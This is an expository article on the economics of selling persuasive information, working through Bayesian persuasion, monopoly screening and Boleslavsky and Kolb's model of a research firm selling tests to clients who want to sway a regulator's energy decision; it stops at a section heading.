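# Selling information to sway a decision maker: optimal menus for an intermediary who controls what the decision maker learns

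## The client, the intermediary and the decision maker

Economists study the sale of persuasive information in a market with three parties: a client who wants a particular decision, a decision maker, and an intermediary who alone can produce the evidence the decision maker will see. The client pays the intermediary for evidence. The intermediary must choose what evidence to offer and at what prices without knowing which decision each client wants or how strongly. The subject draws on an older theory of how control over information can change what a rational person does, and another of how a monopolist sets prices when it cannot tell its customers apart. *The Design and Price of Influence* (Boleslavsky and Kolb, 2025) combines these two theories in a single model, and the case that follows builds on one of its examples.

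An advocacy group wants its country to move away from fossil fuels. A regulator will soon decide which alternative to subsidise. It can back solar power, back nuclear power, or put the matter off and keep things as they are. The right choice turns on a fact that nobody yet knows, say whether builders can finish new reactors near their budget. The group has no means of doing research that the regulator would believe, so it goes to a research firm that has. The group pays, the firm carries out a study, and the regulator looks at how the firm designed the study and at the result, and then decides. Call the group the client, the firm the intermediary and the regulator the decision maker. (Most of the literature calls the client the sender and the decision maker the receiver.)

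None of the three knows whether the reactors will come in near budget, and all three assign it the same probability. Only the client knows how much it would gain from solar and how much from nuclear. The decision maker doesn't need to know this, because the client's preferences don't affect what reactors cost.

A client's motives can stay private even when its name is on the contract. Boleslavsky and Kolb point to American nonprofits organised under section 501(c) of the tax code, which rely largely on donations and need not disclose their sources. Outsiders may know that such a group wants cleaner energy but not which kind its donors want to promote. An activist fund can also build stakes in several companies without disclosing any of them until a holding reaches 5 percent, so outsiders may not know which regulator's ruling would profit it most.

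The intermediary first posts a menu of studies, each with a price. The client then learns its own preferences, reads the menu, and either buys one study or buys nothing. If it buys nothing, no study takes place and the decision maker acts on what it already believed. If it buys a study, it pays the listed price and the intermediary runs the study. The decision maker sees both the study's design and its result, then acts.

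### Tests and beliefs

Economists call a study of this kind an experiment or a signal, but "test" is plainer. A test is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each result for each possible fact. The unknown fact here is a state, which is 1 if reactors come in near budget and 0 if they do not. One possible test has two results, "promising" and "unpromising", and returns "promising" with probability 0.9 if the state is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. These two probabilities fully describe the test, and the intermediary could have chosen others by examining different reactors or using a different standard for "near budget".

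Suppose the decision maker initially believes that state 1 has probability 1/2. This belief is its prior, m. After seeing a result, it uses Bayes' rule to form a new belief, the posterior, which is the probability that the state is 1 and the result occurs, divided by the total probability of the result. The state is 1 and the result is "promising" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the state is 0 and the result is "promising" with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the total probability of "promising" is 0.60. The posterior is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 after "promising" and 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 after "unpromising".

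The average of the posteriors, weighted by the chance of reaching each one, is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which equals the prior. This always holds, because the posterior after a result, times the probability of that result, is the probability that the state is 1 and the result occurs. Summing these products over all results gives the probability that the state is 1, which is the prior m. Intuitively, a regulator who expected a study to raise its belief on average should raise its belief now.

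So nobody can design a test that makes a rational decision maker more optimistic on average. A designer can still gain, because the only restriction is that the posteriors average to the prior. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that for any such spread of posteriors, some test produces exactly that spread. Working out what this allows in the regulator's case takes some geometry, but the paper's best-known example needs only arithmetic.

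### The prosecutor and the judge

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to get the verdict right and considers convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Both initially think the probability of guilt is 30 percent. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order) and must by law report the outcome in full.

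The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent of the time if an investigation settles the matter beyond doubt. The prosecutor's best investigation always returns "guilty" when the defendant is guilty. When the defendant is innocent, it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. The result "guilty" then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge's posterior after seeing it is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. After "innocent" her posterior is 0. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent, and knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

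The investigation leaves the judge no more convinced of guilt than each verdict requires. When she acquits, she is certain of innocence, because any remaining doubt would not help the prosecutor. When she convicts, her belief in guilt is exactly 0.5, the lowest at which she will convict, because a stronger belief would not help the prosecutor either. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70 percent of the time. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 percent who are guilty and the 40 percent whom it clears, which is also 70 percent.

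This works only if the decision maker can see the design and the design conveys some real information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) retells the prosecutor story with a 1/3 prior probability of guilt. If the prosecutor always claims guilt, a judge who knows this learns nothing from the claim and acquits. The prosecutor in the paper instead claims guilt for just under half of the innocent defendants, so that the argument doesn't depend on what the judge does when exactly indifferent.

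A decent judge might not treat the two errors alike. The economist Robertson finds that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion even if the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided that the prosecutor does not underestimate her aversion. For example, if the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the best investigation makes her convict with probability 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, which is still more than 30 percent. But if she requires 0.95 and the prosecutor designs the investigation to reach only 0.9, she never convicts.

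A more serious limit is that the gain depends on the shape of the decision. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the interested party gains if the decision maker is not already doing what that party would like best and small changes in belief around the prior leave the decision unchanged. The judge example meets both conditions. In their example of a lobbyist and a politician, however, the politician can choose any policy on a scale, and sets it equal to her expectation of what would be best for society. Her policy moves in step with her belief, so no study can shift it on average. A study can only change how closely policy follows the facts. The lobbyist's best choice is therefore a study that reveals everything, rather than a slanted one, if the lobbyist's own ideal policy puts more than half its weight on the facts, and no study if it puts less than half.

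The energy regulator is more like the judge. It has three options, and it will choose one of them, delay, over a range of middling beliefs. A study has a large effect if it moves the regulator's belief to the edge of that range, but none if it moves the belief only a little within it.

All of this assumes that whoever picks the test cannot swap it or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where this is roughly true. Major biomedical journals will not consider a randomised clinical trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. Drug makers must submit their trial designs to the American regulator, the FDA, in advance. Tobacco companies have commissioned outside studies on the health effects of smoking, and could limit how precise these were, but would have found it difficult to suppress or distort the results afterwards. Whether a paid intermediary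 can be trusted in the same way is a separate question. The assumption that a researcher can make a test as precise as it likes may also seem strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow respond by redefining the state as whatever the most informative feasible test would find, so that choosing a test means choosing how much of that finding to blur.

### Selling to buyers whose valuations are hidden

Unlike the prosecutor, who ran the investigation without help, the advocacy group has to buy its study from a firm. The firm wants to charge as much as the group is willing to pay, but doesn't know how much that is. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out what a monopolist does in this position when its goods differ in quality. The monopolist knows how tastes are distributed among its customers but not the taste of any particular customer, so it offers everyone the same menu of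 qualities and prices and lets each buyer choose.

A seller offers two firms a market report in a full version and a summary, both of which cost nothing to copy. The small firm would pay up to 100 for the full report and 60 for the summary. The large firm would pay up to 180 for the full report and 90 for the summary. If the seller could tell the firms apart, it would sell each the full report, at 100 and 180, and earn 280.

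The seller cannot tell the two firms apart, so the large firm can pass for the small one and pay 100 for the full report. Selling the full report to both at 100 brings in 200. Selling it at 180 brings in only 180, because the small firm won't buy. The seller can instead offer the summary at 60 and the full report at 150. The small firm takes the summary and breaks even. The large firm would gain 90 − 60 = 30 from the summary and 180 − 150 = 30 from the full report, so it is willing to take the full report. At 149 it would strictly prefer the full report. With the full report at 150, the menu brings in 210, more than either single price.

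The menu must satisfy two constraints. Under the participation constraint, each buyer must do at least as well by buying as by staying away. Under the incentive constraint, each buyer must do at least as well with the item meant for it as with the item meant for the other. The participation constraint limits the small firm's price, and the incentive constraint limits the large firm's. The large firm keeps 30 as information rent only because the seller cannot tell which firm is which.

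The menu sells the small firm a worse product than it would like to buy, even though the better one costs nothing to supply. The seller loses 40 from the small firm but gains 50 from the large one, because the large firm finds the summary a poor substitute. The seller's best choice depends on the mix of customers. With two small firms for every large one, selling everybody the full report at 100 brings in 300, against 270 from the menu. With three large firms for every small one, the seller earns most by charging 180 and selling only to the large firms. Mussa and Rosen find the same pattern where better quality costs more to make, and show that some degradation is then always profitable. At the efficient quality, the less eager buyer values the last bit of quality at just what it costs to produce. Reducing that buyer's quality slightly therefore costs the seller almost nothing, but lets the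 seller raise the eager buyer's price by a larger amount.

A seller could haggle, hold auctions or use some other procedure, but the revelation principle in Myerson (1981), *Optimal Auction Design*, explains why it is enough to consider posted menus. In any selling procedure, each buyer acts in a way that depends on its valuation. The seller could instead ask the buyer for its valuation and promise to act on its behalf just as it would have acted. The outcome is the same, and the buyer has no reason to lie, because lying would not make the seller act any better on its behalf. So the seller can consider only schemes in which each buyer states its valuation, gets the item and price listed for that valuation, and finds it best to be honest. For the research firm, that means one study and one price for each kind of client, subject to the participation and incentive constraints.

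Myerson also separates two reasons why a buyer's valuation may be hidden. Someone bidding for a painting may enjoy looking at it more than others can guess, or may know that it is an old master, not a copy. The clients in Boleslavsky and Kolb's model have hidden tastes but no hidden knowledge of the state. The regulator may therefore learn from a group's purchase that the group likes nuclear power, but learns nothing about reactor costs until it sees the result.

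Among the buyers of reports, the large firm valued every report more than the small firm did, so only the large firm had a reason to pretend to be the small one. Among the research firm's clients, though, a group that would pay little for a study likely to favour solar may pay a great deal for one likely to favour nuclear, so it isn't obvious in advance which clients will pose as which.

### The assumptions and a running example

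Boleslavsky and Kolb's model rests on these assumptions:

- The state is either 0 or 1.
- Client, intermediary and decision maker share the prior m, and none of them knows the state.
- The decision maker sees which test the intermediary ran, and its result.
- Tests cost the intermediary nothing.
- The client's fee does not depend on the result.
- If the client refuses to buy, nobody learns anything new.

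Tests cost nothing to run, so if the intermediary sells a client something other than the test that client would like best, the cause must be the pricing problem and not the expense of research. Boleslavsky and Kolb expect small costs to change the menu little.

Charging a fixed fee, rather than one that depends on the test result, is only a mild restriction. Suppose a test has a 60 percent chance of a favourable result, and the intermediary charges 100 if the result is favourable and nothing otherwise. A client that cares only about its average payoff would treat this as a fee of 60, and the intermediary would also expect to receive 60, since both sides hold the same prior. A fee tied to the result would also tempt the intermediary to tamper with the findings, and a decision maker who suspected this would stop listening. Sellers of data use both arrangements. *Markets for Information* (Bergemann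 and Bonatti, 2018), a survey mostly about sales to firms that act on the data themselves, distinguishes buyers who pay for an information source beforehand from buyers who pay for particular findings.

The decision maker can choose L (solar, in the energy case), R (nuclear) or the safe default S (putting the matter off), which always has a payoff of 0. L has a payoff of a in state 0 and a − 1 in state 1. If the decision maker believes the state is 1 with probability x, the expected payoff of L is a − x, which is positive only when x is below a. R has a payoff of −b in state 0 and 1 − b in state 1, so its expected payoff is x − b, which is positive only when x is above b. The decision maker therefore chooses L when x is at most a, R when x is at least b, and S in between, where the prior lies. Other payoffs with the same two thresholds would lead to the same results.

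A single number θ (theta), called the client's type, describes its preference. Action R is worth θ to the client, L is worth 1 − θ, and S is worth 0. A client with θ = 0 gains 1 from solar and nothing from nuclear. At θ = 1/2 it gains 0.5 from either. At θ = 3/2 it gains 1.5 from nuclear and loses 0.5 from solar, so it would rather have the decision put off than have solar chosen.

The running example, taken from Boleslavsky and Kolb's illustrations, sets a = 1/4 and b = 2/3, with types spread evenly from 0 to 3/2. A third of clients prefer solar, a third prefer nuclear but would take solar over delay, and a third would take delay over solar. The prior is 1/2 in one version and 3/10 in the other.

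The prior matters a good deal. Take the test from earlier, in which "promising" has probability 0.9 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 0. At a prior of 1/2, its posteriors are 0.75 and 0.125, so the regulator always acts, backing nuclear 60 percent of the time and solar 40 percent. Every client gains from the test, from 0.4 at θ = 0 to 0.7 at θ = 3/2. At a prior of 3/10, the posteriors are about 0.56 and 0.06. The higher one is below 2/3, so the regulator never backs nuclear. It puts the matter off 48 percent of the time and backs solar the other 52 percent, and a client with θ = 3/2 would pay up to 0.26 to prevent the test.

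## What tests can make the decision maker do

The advocacy group cares about a study only because it affects what the regulator does, so the group can value a study in advance from the probability qL that the regulator will choose L (solar) and the probability qR that it will choose R (nuclear). Boleslavsky and Kolb call the pair (qL, qR) an influence bundle, or bundle. A bundle is worth (1 − θ)qL + θqR to a group of type θ. The regulator chooses S (delay) with the remaining probability, qS = 1 − qL − qR.

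The "promising" or "unpromising" test gives the bundle (0.4, 0.6) if the prior is 1/2 and (0.52, 0) if it is 3/10. A study of steel prices and a study of past construction projects are the same product to the group if they lead to the same bundle. The firm can therefore write its menu as a list of bundles with prices and work out later which study to run for each.

The firm cannot offer every bundle, though. Many clients who prefer nuclear would like to buy (0, 1), but no study can make a regulator with a prior of 1/2 choose nuclear for certain. The firm is like the designer in *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris's (2019) survey of the field, who influences what people do by choosing what they learn but cannot force an action on them. The firm therefore needs to know its feasible set, the set of all bundles that some test can bring about.

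### From results to recommendations

A test can have any number of results, so nobody could find the feasible set by checking tests one at a time. Three results turn out to be enough. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and the firm's study grades the reactor programme as follows:

| Grade | Probability | Regulator's posterior | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.20 | 0.9 | R |
| Good | 0.30 | 0.7 | R |
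| Mixed | 0.15 | 0.5 | S |
| Poor | 0.35 | 0.1 | L |

The regulator backs nuclear at any belief of 2/3 or higher, so it chooses nuclear after both "excellent" and "good". If the firm merges these two grades into a single result, "choose nuclear", that result has probability 0.5, and the regulator's posterior after it is (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.5 = 0.78, still above 2/3. The regulator knows less but makes the same choice in every case, and the bundle is (0.35, 0.5) with either version of the study.

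Merging test results that lead to the same action doesn't change what the regulator does, because its expected payoff from each action is linear in its belief. If nuclear is the best choice at 0.7 and at 0.9, it is also the best choice at every belief in between, which is where the merged posterior lies. So the firm loses nothing by considering only tests with at most three results, "choose L", "choose S" and "choose R", as long as the regulator is willing to follow each recommendation. Economists call this condition obedience. The regulator is free to ignore the recommendation, but it complies because, given how the firm designed the test, the recommended action is the best one for the regulator itself.

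Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general version and note that it closely resembles the revelation principle. The difference is that the revelation principle takes what people know as given, while the designer of a test chooses what they will know.

Merging test results that lead to the same choice can change that choice if the decision maker's payoff isn't linear in its belief. Suppose an official dislikes going on record while in doubt, and so publishes an opinion at beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9 but not at 0.5. Merging the two results that lead to publication may leave the official with a belief of 0.5, and then it publishes nothing. *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) gives the conditions under which a sender can still restrict itself to recommendations.

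Recommendations can also fail when several decision makers have to guess what the others will do. In *What it is to Obey*, Whitmeyer (2026) constructs a game in which two people each have a target action. One of them, picked at random, does best by choosing its target whatever the other does. The other does best by choosing its target if its partner does and avoiding it otherwise. If the designer tells each person only its target, neither knows which role it has, and they may equally well both choose their targets or both avoid them. If the designer also tells them their roles, the first person chooses its target and the second does the same, so the outcome the designer wants is the only one possible. Whitmeyer shows that recommendations are enough in all such games only if the designer assumes that people will settle on the outcome it likes best. A lone regulator has nobody to coordinate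 with, so the problem arises only when it is exactly indifferent between two actions.

### Three limits on a bundle

Boleslavsky and Kolb find the feasible set by combining obedience with the rule that the posteriors average to the prior. With prior m and thresholds a and b, some test can bring about the bundle (qL, qR) if and only if neither probability is negative and

- qL + qR ≤ 1
- (b − a)qL − (1 − b)qR ≤ b − m (the limit on L)
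- (b − a)qR − a·qL ≤ m − a (the limit on R).

The first line holds because the decision maker takes one action. The other two come from what the decision maker must believe to take each action.

The limit on L comes from the average distance of the posteriors below b, where a posterior above b counts as a negative distance. This average is b − m, because the posteriors average to m. The decision maker chooses L only if its belief is at most a, and so at least b − a below b. It chooses S only if its belief is at most b. When it chooses R, its belief may be above b, but by no more than 1 − b, because no belief can exceed 1. The average distance is therefore at least (b − a)qL − (1 − b)qR, so this expression can't be more than b − m.

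The limit on R follows from how far the posteriors lie above a, which is m − a on average. A posterior that leads to R is at least b − a above a, one that leads to S is at or above a, and one that leads to L can be below a by no more than a itself.

With thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 and a prior of 1/2, the limit on L becomes qL ≤ 0.4 + 0.8qR, and the limit on R becomes qR ≤ 0.6 + 0.6qL. A study that never leads the regulator to back nuclear can make it back solar at most 40 percent of the time. Each 10-point increase in the probability of nuclear raises the limit on solar by 8 points, until the two probabilities add up to 1. Raising the probability of one action raises the limit on the other because a study can push the regulator's belief far down in some cases only if it pushes the belief up in others.

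Every test therefore respects the three limits. It remains to show that any bundle within them comes from some test. The construction uses a number t between 0 and 1 to set the decision maker's belief when it takes each action. At t = 0, the beliefs are the lowest at which it still takes each action, which are 0 for L, a for S and b for R. At t = 1, they are the highest, which are a, b and 1. In between, each belief rises linearly with t. The average of the three beliefs, weighted by the probabilities the bundle gives to the actions, is at most m at t = 0 because of the limit on R, and at least m at t = 1 because of the limit on L. The average changes continuously with t, so it equals m for some t. A test with these posteriors exists because any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some test.

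For the earlier bundle (0.35, 0.5) and a prior of 1/2, the average belief is about 0.37 with the dial at 0 and 0.69 with the dial at 1. It equals the prior when the dial is at about 0.41. At that setting, the regulator's belief is about 0.10 when it chooses solar, 0.42 when it delays and 0.80 when it chooses nuclear. To produce these beliefs, the firm recommends nuclear with probability 0.80 in state 1 and 0.20 in state 0, solar with probability 0.07 in state 1 and 0.63 in state 0, and delay otherwise.

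*The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (Doval and Eilat, 2023) gives a more general result, for any finite number of states and actions. It starts from how often a person takes each action, without data on the state in which each action was taken, and asks whether the person could have been learning something about the state and acting on it. One condition applies to each state. Each action has a lowest probability of that state at which it is still a best choice, and the average of these probabilities, weighted by how often each action is taken, must not exceed the state's prior probability. In the regulator's case, the lowest probabilities of state 1 are 0 for L, a for S and b for R, and the condition is the limit on R. For state 0 they are 1 − a, 1 − b and 0, and the condition is the limit on L. Doval and Eilat also need a condition on how the person ranks each pair of actions, but it adds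 nothing when there are only two states.

The analyst's version gives a way to catch a wrong assumption. Suppose regulators with a prior of 3/10 and thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 backed nuclear in half of many similar cases. No test can make them back it more than 45 percent of the time, so their prior or their thresholds must differ from what the analyst assumed.

### The tests at the corners

The 45 percent comes from R*, the test that makes R as likely as possible. The decision maker chooses R only when its belief is at least b, so these cases alone contribute at least b × qR to the average posterior, which is m. So qR can't be more than m/b. It equals m/b only if the belief is exactly b whenever the decision maker chooses R and exactly 0 the rest of the time. At a belief of 0 the decision maker chooses L, so R* produces the bundle (1 − m/b, m/b).

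This test works like the prosecutor's investigation, except after an unfavourable result. The judge then fell back on her default, but the regulator becomes certain that reactors will run over budget, so it backs solar instead of going back to delaying.

The firm can't avoid this by making the bad result milder. The regulator will delay after the bad result only if it still believes state 1 has a probability of at least a. But then the firm must sometimes give the bad result in state 1, when it could have recommended nuclear. To make R as likely as possible, the firm must recommend R every time the state is 1. Any other result then proves that the state is 0, and the regulator will follow only a recommendation of L.

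The test L* works the same way in reverse. The intermediary recommends L whenever the state is 0, and in state 1 just often enough that the belief after that recommendation is a. Any other result proves that the state is 1, so the decision maker chooses R. The bundle is ((1 − m)/(1 − a), (m − a)/(1 − a)).

Two more corners maximize the probability of one risky action while ruling out the other. The probability of R is at most (m − a)/(b − a) when L never happens, and the probability of L is at most (b − m)/(b − a) when R never happens. Reaching either maximum requires posteriors of exactly a and b. The last corner is (0, 0), which the intermediary reaches by revealing nothing, or too little to make the decision maker take a risky action.

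| Corner | Posteriors | Bundle at prior 1/2 | Bundle at prior 3/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L* | a and 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.933, 0.067) |
| R* | 0 and b | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| Most L without any R | a and b | (0.4, 0) | (0.88, 0) |
| Most R without any L | a and b | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.12) |

At a prior of 1/2, ruling out solar lowers the probability that the regulator chooses nuclear from 75 percent to 60 percent. At a prior of 3/10, it lowers that probability from 45 percent to 12 percent, and the regulator delays the other 88 percent of the time. Only a client that strongly dislikes solar would accept such a large reduction.

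The last two rows of the table have the same posteriors with the same probabilities but give different bundles. The regulator is indifferent between solar and delay at a belief of exactly 1/4, and between delay and nuclear at exactly 2/3, so it is willing to follow either recommendation at each threshold. Boleslavsky and Kolb therefore treat the recommendation as part of the test. Papers on persuasion often assume instead that an indifferent decision maker does whatever the interested party prefers, but that doesn't settle the choice when clients prefer different actions. An intermediary can avoid ties by changing the test slightly. If it leaves the belief at 0.26 instead of 0.25, the regulator strictly prefers delay to solar, and the chance of nuclear falls only from 60 to 59 percent.

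### Balanced and unbalanced cases

On a chart with qL on the horizontal axis and qR on the vertical axis, the bundles whose probabilities add up to at most 1 fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The feasible set is a five-sided shape inside this triangle. At a prior of 1/2, its corners are (0, 0), (0.4, 0), L* at (0.667, 0.333), R* at (0.25, 0.75) and (0, 0.6). The limit on L forms the edge from (0.4, 0) to L*, and the limit on R forms the edge from (0, 0.6) to R*. The edge between L* and R* lies on the long side of the triangle. The set excludes the triangle's corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one action is certain.

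L and R are equally likely along the diagonal through the origin. At a prior of 1/2, L* lies below the diagonal and R* lies above it, so each action is the more likely one under the test that maximizes its probability. Boleslavsky and Kolb call this case balanced. A prior of 3/10 gives an unbalanced case, in which the whole shape sits lower and further to the right, and both L* and R* lie below the diagonal. Even if a client buys the test most favourable to nuclear, the regulator chooses solar 55 percent of the time.

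A prior m is balanced when b < 2m < 1 + a. The left inequality means that R* gives R a probability m/b of more than one half. The right inequality means that L* makes L likelier than R, since it is equivalent to 1 − m > m − a. In the running example, the balanced priors lie between 1/3 and 5/8. Below 1/3, solar is the likelier action under every test on the long side. Between 5/8 and 2/3, nuclear is, which is the same case with the labels swapped. At least one inequality always holds, since both could fail only if b were at least 1 + a.

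Some decision makers are never in an unbalanced case. R* can make L the likelier action only at priors below b/2. Since the prior must also be above a, this requires b to be more than twice a. Similarly, L* can make R the likelier action only if 1 − a is more than twice 1 − b. A regulator that delays only at beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 meets neither requirement, so its case is balanced at any prior in that range. The regulator in the running example backs nuclear only at beliefs of at least 2/3 but delays at beliefs as low as 1/4, so it can start far from backing nuclear and still be undecided.

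The diagonal also contains the neutral tests, under which L and R are equally likely. In the balanced case, the diagonal leaves the feasible set through the long side, so an intermediary can make the decision maker choose L and R with probability 1/2 each and never choose S. In the unbalanced case, it leaves earlier, through the limit on R, where both probabilities equal (m − a)/(b − 2a). At a prior of 3/10, this point is (0.3, 0.3), and the regulator puts the matter off the other 40 percent of the time.

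### Different tests, same bundle

On the long side of the feasible set, an intermediary can produce every bundle except L* and R* with more than one test. Suppose that at a prior of 1/2 the firm wants to produce (0.5, 0.5). It could pick L* with probability 0.6 and R* with probability 0.4, which leaves the regulator with a belief of 0, 1/4, 2/3 or 1. It could also merge the two low beliefs into 0.2 and the two high ones into 0.8, each with probability 1/2. It could then spread these posteriors out to 0.1 and 0.9, or to 0 and 1, which reveals the state completely, or bring them as close together as 0.25 and 0.75. The regulator chooses solar half the time and nuclear half the time under all of these tests, so every client values them equally and the firm can charge the same for each. The regulator prefers the more revealing tests because they lead it to the right action more often.

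On either sloping side, only one test produces each bundle. A bundle lies on the limit on R only if every belief is as low as its action allows, which is 0 when the decision maker chooses L, a when it chooses S and b when it chooses R. If the intermediary raised any of these beliefs, the average would exceed the prior. On the limit on L, the beliefs for the same three actions must be a, b and 1. The neutral bundle (0.3, 0.3) at a prior of 3/10 therefore comes from only one test, which has three results. The regulator's posterior is 0 with probability 0.3, 1/4 with probability 0.4 and 2/3 with probability 0.3. An interested party that designed its own test, like the prosecutor, would need only two results.

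A firm that sold ordinary goods would have more freedom. Suppose a dealer has a red car and a blue car, and a customer wants at most one of them. The dealer can sell the blue car for certain, or it can sell a lottery ticket that gives the customer the red car with probability 0.2, the blue car with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. It can raise either chance without changing the other as long as the total is at most 1, so it can offer every point in the triangle. The research firm can offer only about 70 percent of the triangle's area at a prior of 1/2, and about half of it at 3/10. The shape of its feasible set also means that it sometimes can't raise one chance without raising the other. At a prior of 1/2, once it has raised the chance of nuclear to 60 percent with no chance of solar, it can add another 6 percentage points of nuclear only if it also adds at least 10 points of solar.

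## What clients will pay and why they understate it

The research firm has to choose which of its feasible bundles to sell and at what prices. How hard that is depends on whether groups want different decisions, or all want the same decision and differ only in how much they care.

### When every client wants the same action

Suppose every group wants nuclear and gains nothing from solar or delay, and the groups differ only in how much they value nuclear. Boleslavsky and Kolb don't consider this case, but a short derivation from their feasible set shows that the firm should sell a single test, R*, at a single price.

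Suppose the regulator backing nuclear is worth v to a group, where v is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With a prior of 1/2, R* makes the regulator back nuclear 75 percent of the time, so a group will pay up to 0.75v for R*. If the firm charges 0.375, the groups with v of at least 1/2 buy, and the firm earns 0.1875 per group on average.

The firm would not earn more by adding a weaker, cheaper test for the groups that stay away, such as one that leads to nuclear 37.5 percent of the time. R* can be treated as two portions of 37.5 percentage points each, so a group that buys the weaker test buys one portion and a group that buys R* buys both. To sell a portion only to groups with v above some cutoff c, the firm has to charge 0.375c, so the portion brings in 0.375c(1 − c). This is largest at c = 1/2 for either portion. The firm therefore wants the same groups to buy both portions,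 which leaves nobody to buy the weaker test. The same is true if R* is divided into more portions. If v has some other distribution, the best cutoff changes, but it is still the same for every portion.

The seller of market reports gained from offering a summary because it was worth 60 percent as much as the full report to the small firm, but only 50 percent as much to the large firm. A test that gives half the chance of nuclear is worth exactly half as much to every group, so the firm can't use it to charge the keener groups more. The economists Riley and Zeckhauser proved in 1983 that a seller of any single good does best with one take-it-or-leave-it price, and gains nothing by haggling or selling a chance of getting the good.

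*Multiproduct Haggling* (Thanassoulis 2001) showed that this result fails when a seller has two goods and buyers disagree about which is better. In one example, a shop sells two models of television to customers who each want one set and value each model at between 5 and 6. The shop's best fixed price is about 5.10 for either model, which brings in 5.049 per customer. If the shop also sells, for 0.04 less, a ticket that delivers one of the two models at random, it earns 5.060. Customers who like both models about equally take the ticket, and so do a few who would otherwise have bought nothing. Customers with a clear favourite still pay full price to avoid the risk of getting the other model. The gain is only 0.2 percent, but it is over 8 percent in another of Thanassoulis's examples. Tour operators do something similar when they sell a cheaper holiday in a chosen country and choose the resort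 later.

*Optimal Hotelling Auctions* (Loertscher and Muir, 2024) comes closer to the research firm's problem. Each buyer is at a point x between 0 and 1, with one good at each end, and values each good at a common base value minus the distance to it. If the base value is 1, the good at 1 is worth x and the good at 0 is worth 1 − x, just as nuclear and solar are worth θ and 1 − θ to a group. Loertscher and Muir find that a seller should sell the two goods separately if and only if no buyer gains from both. Otherwise the best way of selling includes a lottery over the two goods. Many of the research firm's clients would gain from either solar or nuclear, so it too has a reason to offer more than one test at one price.

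### What a test is worth to each client

The most a client will pay for a test is (1 − θ)qL + θqR, which equals qL + θ(qR − qL). Only the second term depends on the client. The difference qR − qL is the tilt of the test. Clients with higher θ will pay more for a test with positive tilt, where R is the more likely action, and less for one with negative tilt, where L is more likely. A neutral test has a tilt of zero and is worth the same to every client.

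A client is left-leaning if θ is below 1/2, neutral if θ is 1/2, and right-leaning if θ is above 1/2. Clients with θ from 0 to 1 are moderates, who would not mind either risky action. Clients with θ below 0 or above 1 are extremists, who would pay to prevent one of those actions.

Boleslavsky and Kolb derive these preferences from a standard model of politics. Place solar at 0 on a line, delay at 1/2 and nuclear at 1, and let θ be the client's ideal point on that line. The client loses the square of the distance between its ideal point and the policy, and gains a bonus of 3/4 if the regulator does anything other than delay. A client at θ = 0 gets 3/4 from solar and −1/4 from delay, so replacing delay with solar is worth 1. For any θ, replacing delay with solar is worth 1 − θ, and replacing it with nuclear is worth θ.

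In the running example, the corner tests and the neutral tests have these values:

| Test | Tilt | θ = 0 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 | θ = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L*, prior 1/2 | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| R*, prior 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Neutral, prior 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L*, prior 3/10 | −0.867 | 0.933 | 0.5 | 0.067 | −0.367 |
| R*, prior 3/10 | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
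| Neutral, prior 3/10 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At a prior of 3/10, the value of R*, the test that makes nuclear most likely, falls as θ rises. The clients who want nuclear most will pay the least for R*, because even this test leads to solar more often than to nuclear.

### If the intermediary could see the type

If clients' preferences were public, the intermediary would sell each client the test that client values most and charge the full amount the client would pay for it. Boleslavsky and Kolb show that this test is L* for every left-leaning client and R* for every right-leaning one. A moderate doesn't want the decision maker to delay, so its favourite test lies on the long side of the feasible set, at the end nearer to the action it prefers.

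Even the most extreme clients in the running example, with θ = 3/2, want R*. Along the limit on R, each extra point of solar allows 0.6 more points of nuclear. Together, these changes are worth (1 − θ) + 0.6θ to the client, which is positive as long as θ is below 2.5. A client with a higher θ would prefer a test with less solar than R*, even though it would also have less nuclear, but Boleslavsky and Kolb assume that no client's type is beyond such a bound.

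When the intermediary can see each client's type and the prior is 1/2, its price falls from 0.667 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ = 1/2, then rises to 1 at θ = 3/2. The neutral client, at θ = 1/2, pays least because it has no favourite and so gains nothing from being able to choose between the two tests. When the prior is 3/10, the price falls from 0.933 at θ = 0 to 0.5 at θ = 1/2 and 0.4 at θ = 3/2. The average price is 0.694 at the first prior and 0.539 at the second, and clients keep no surplus at either.

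### Who pretends to be whom

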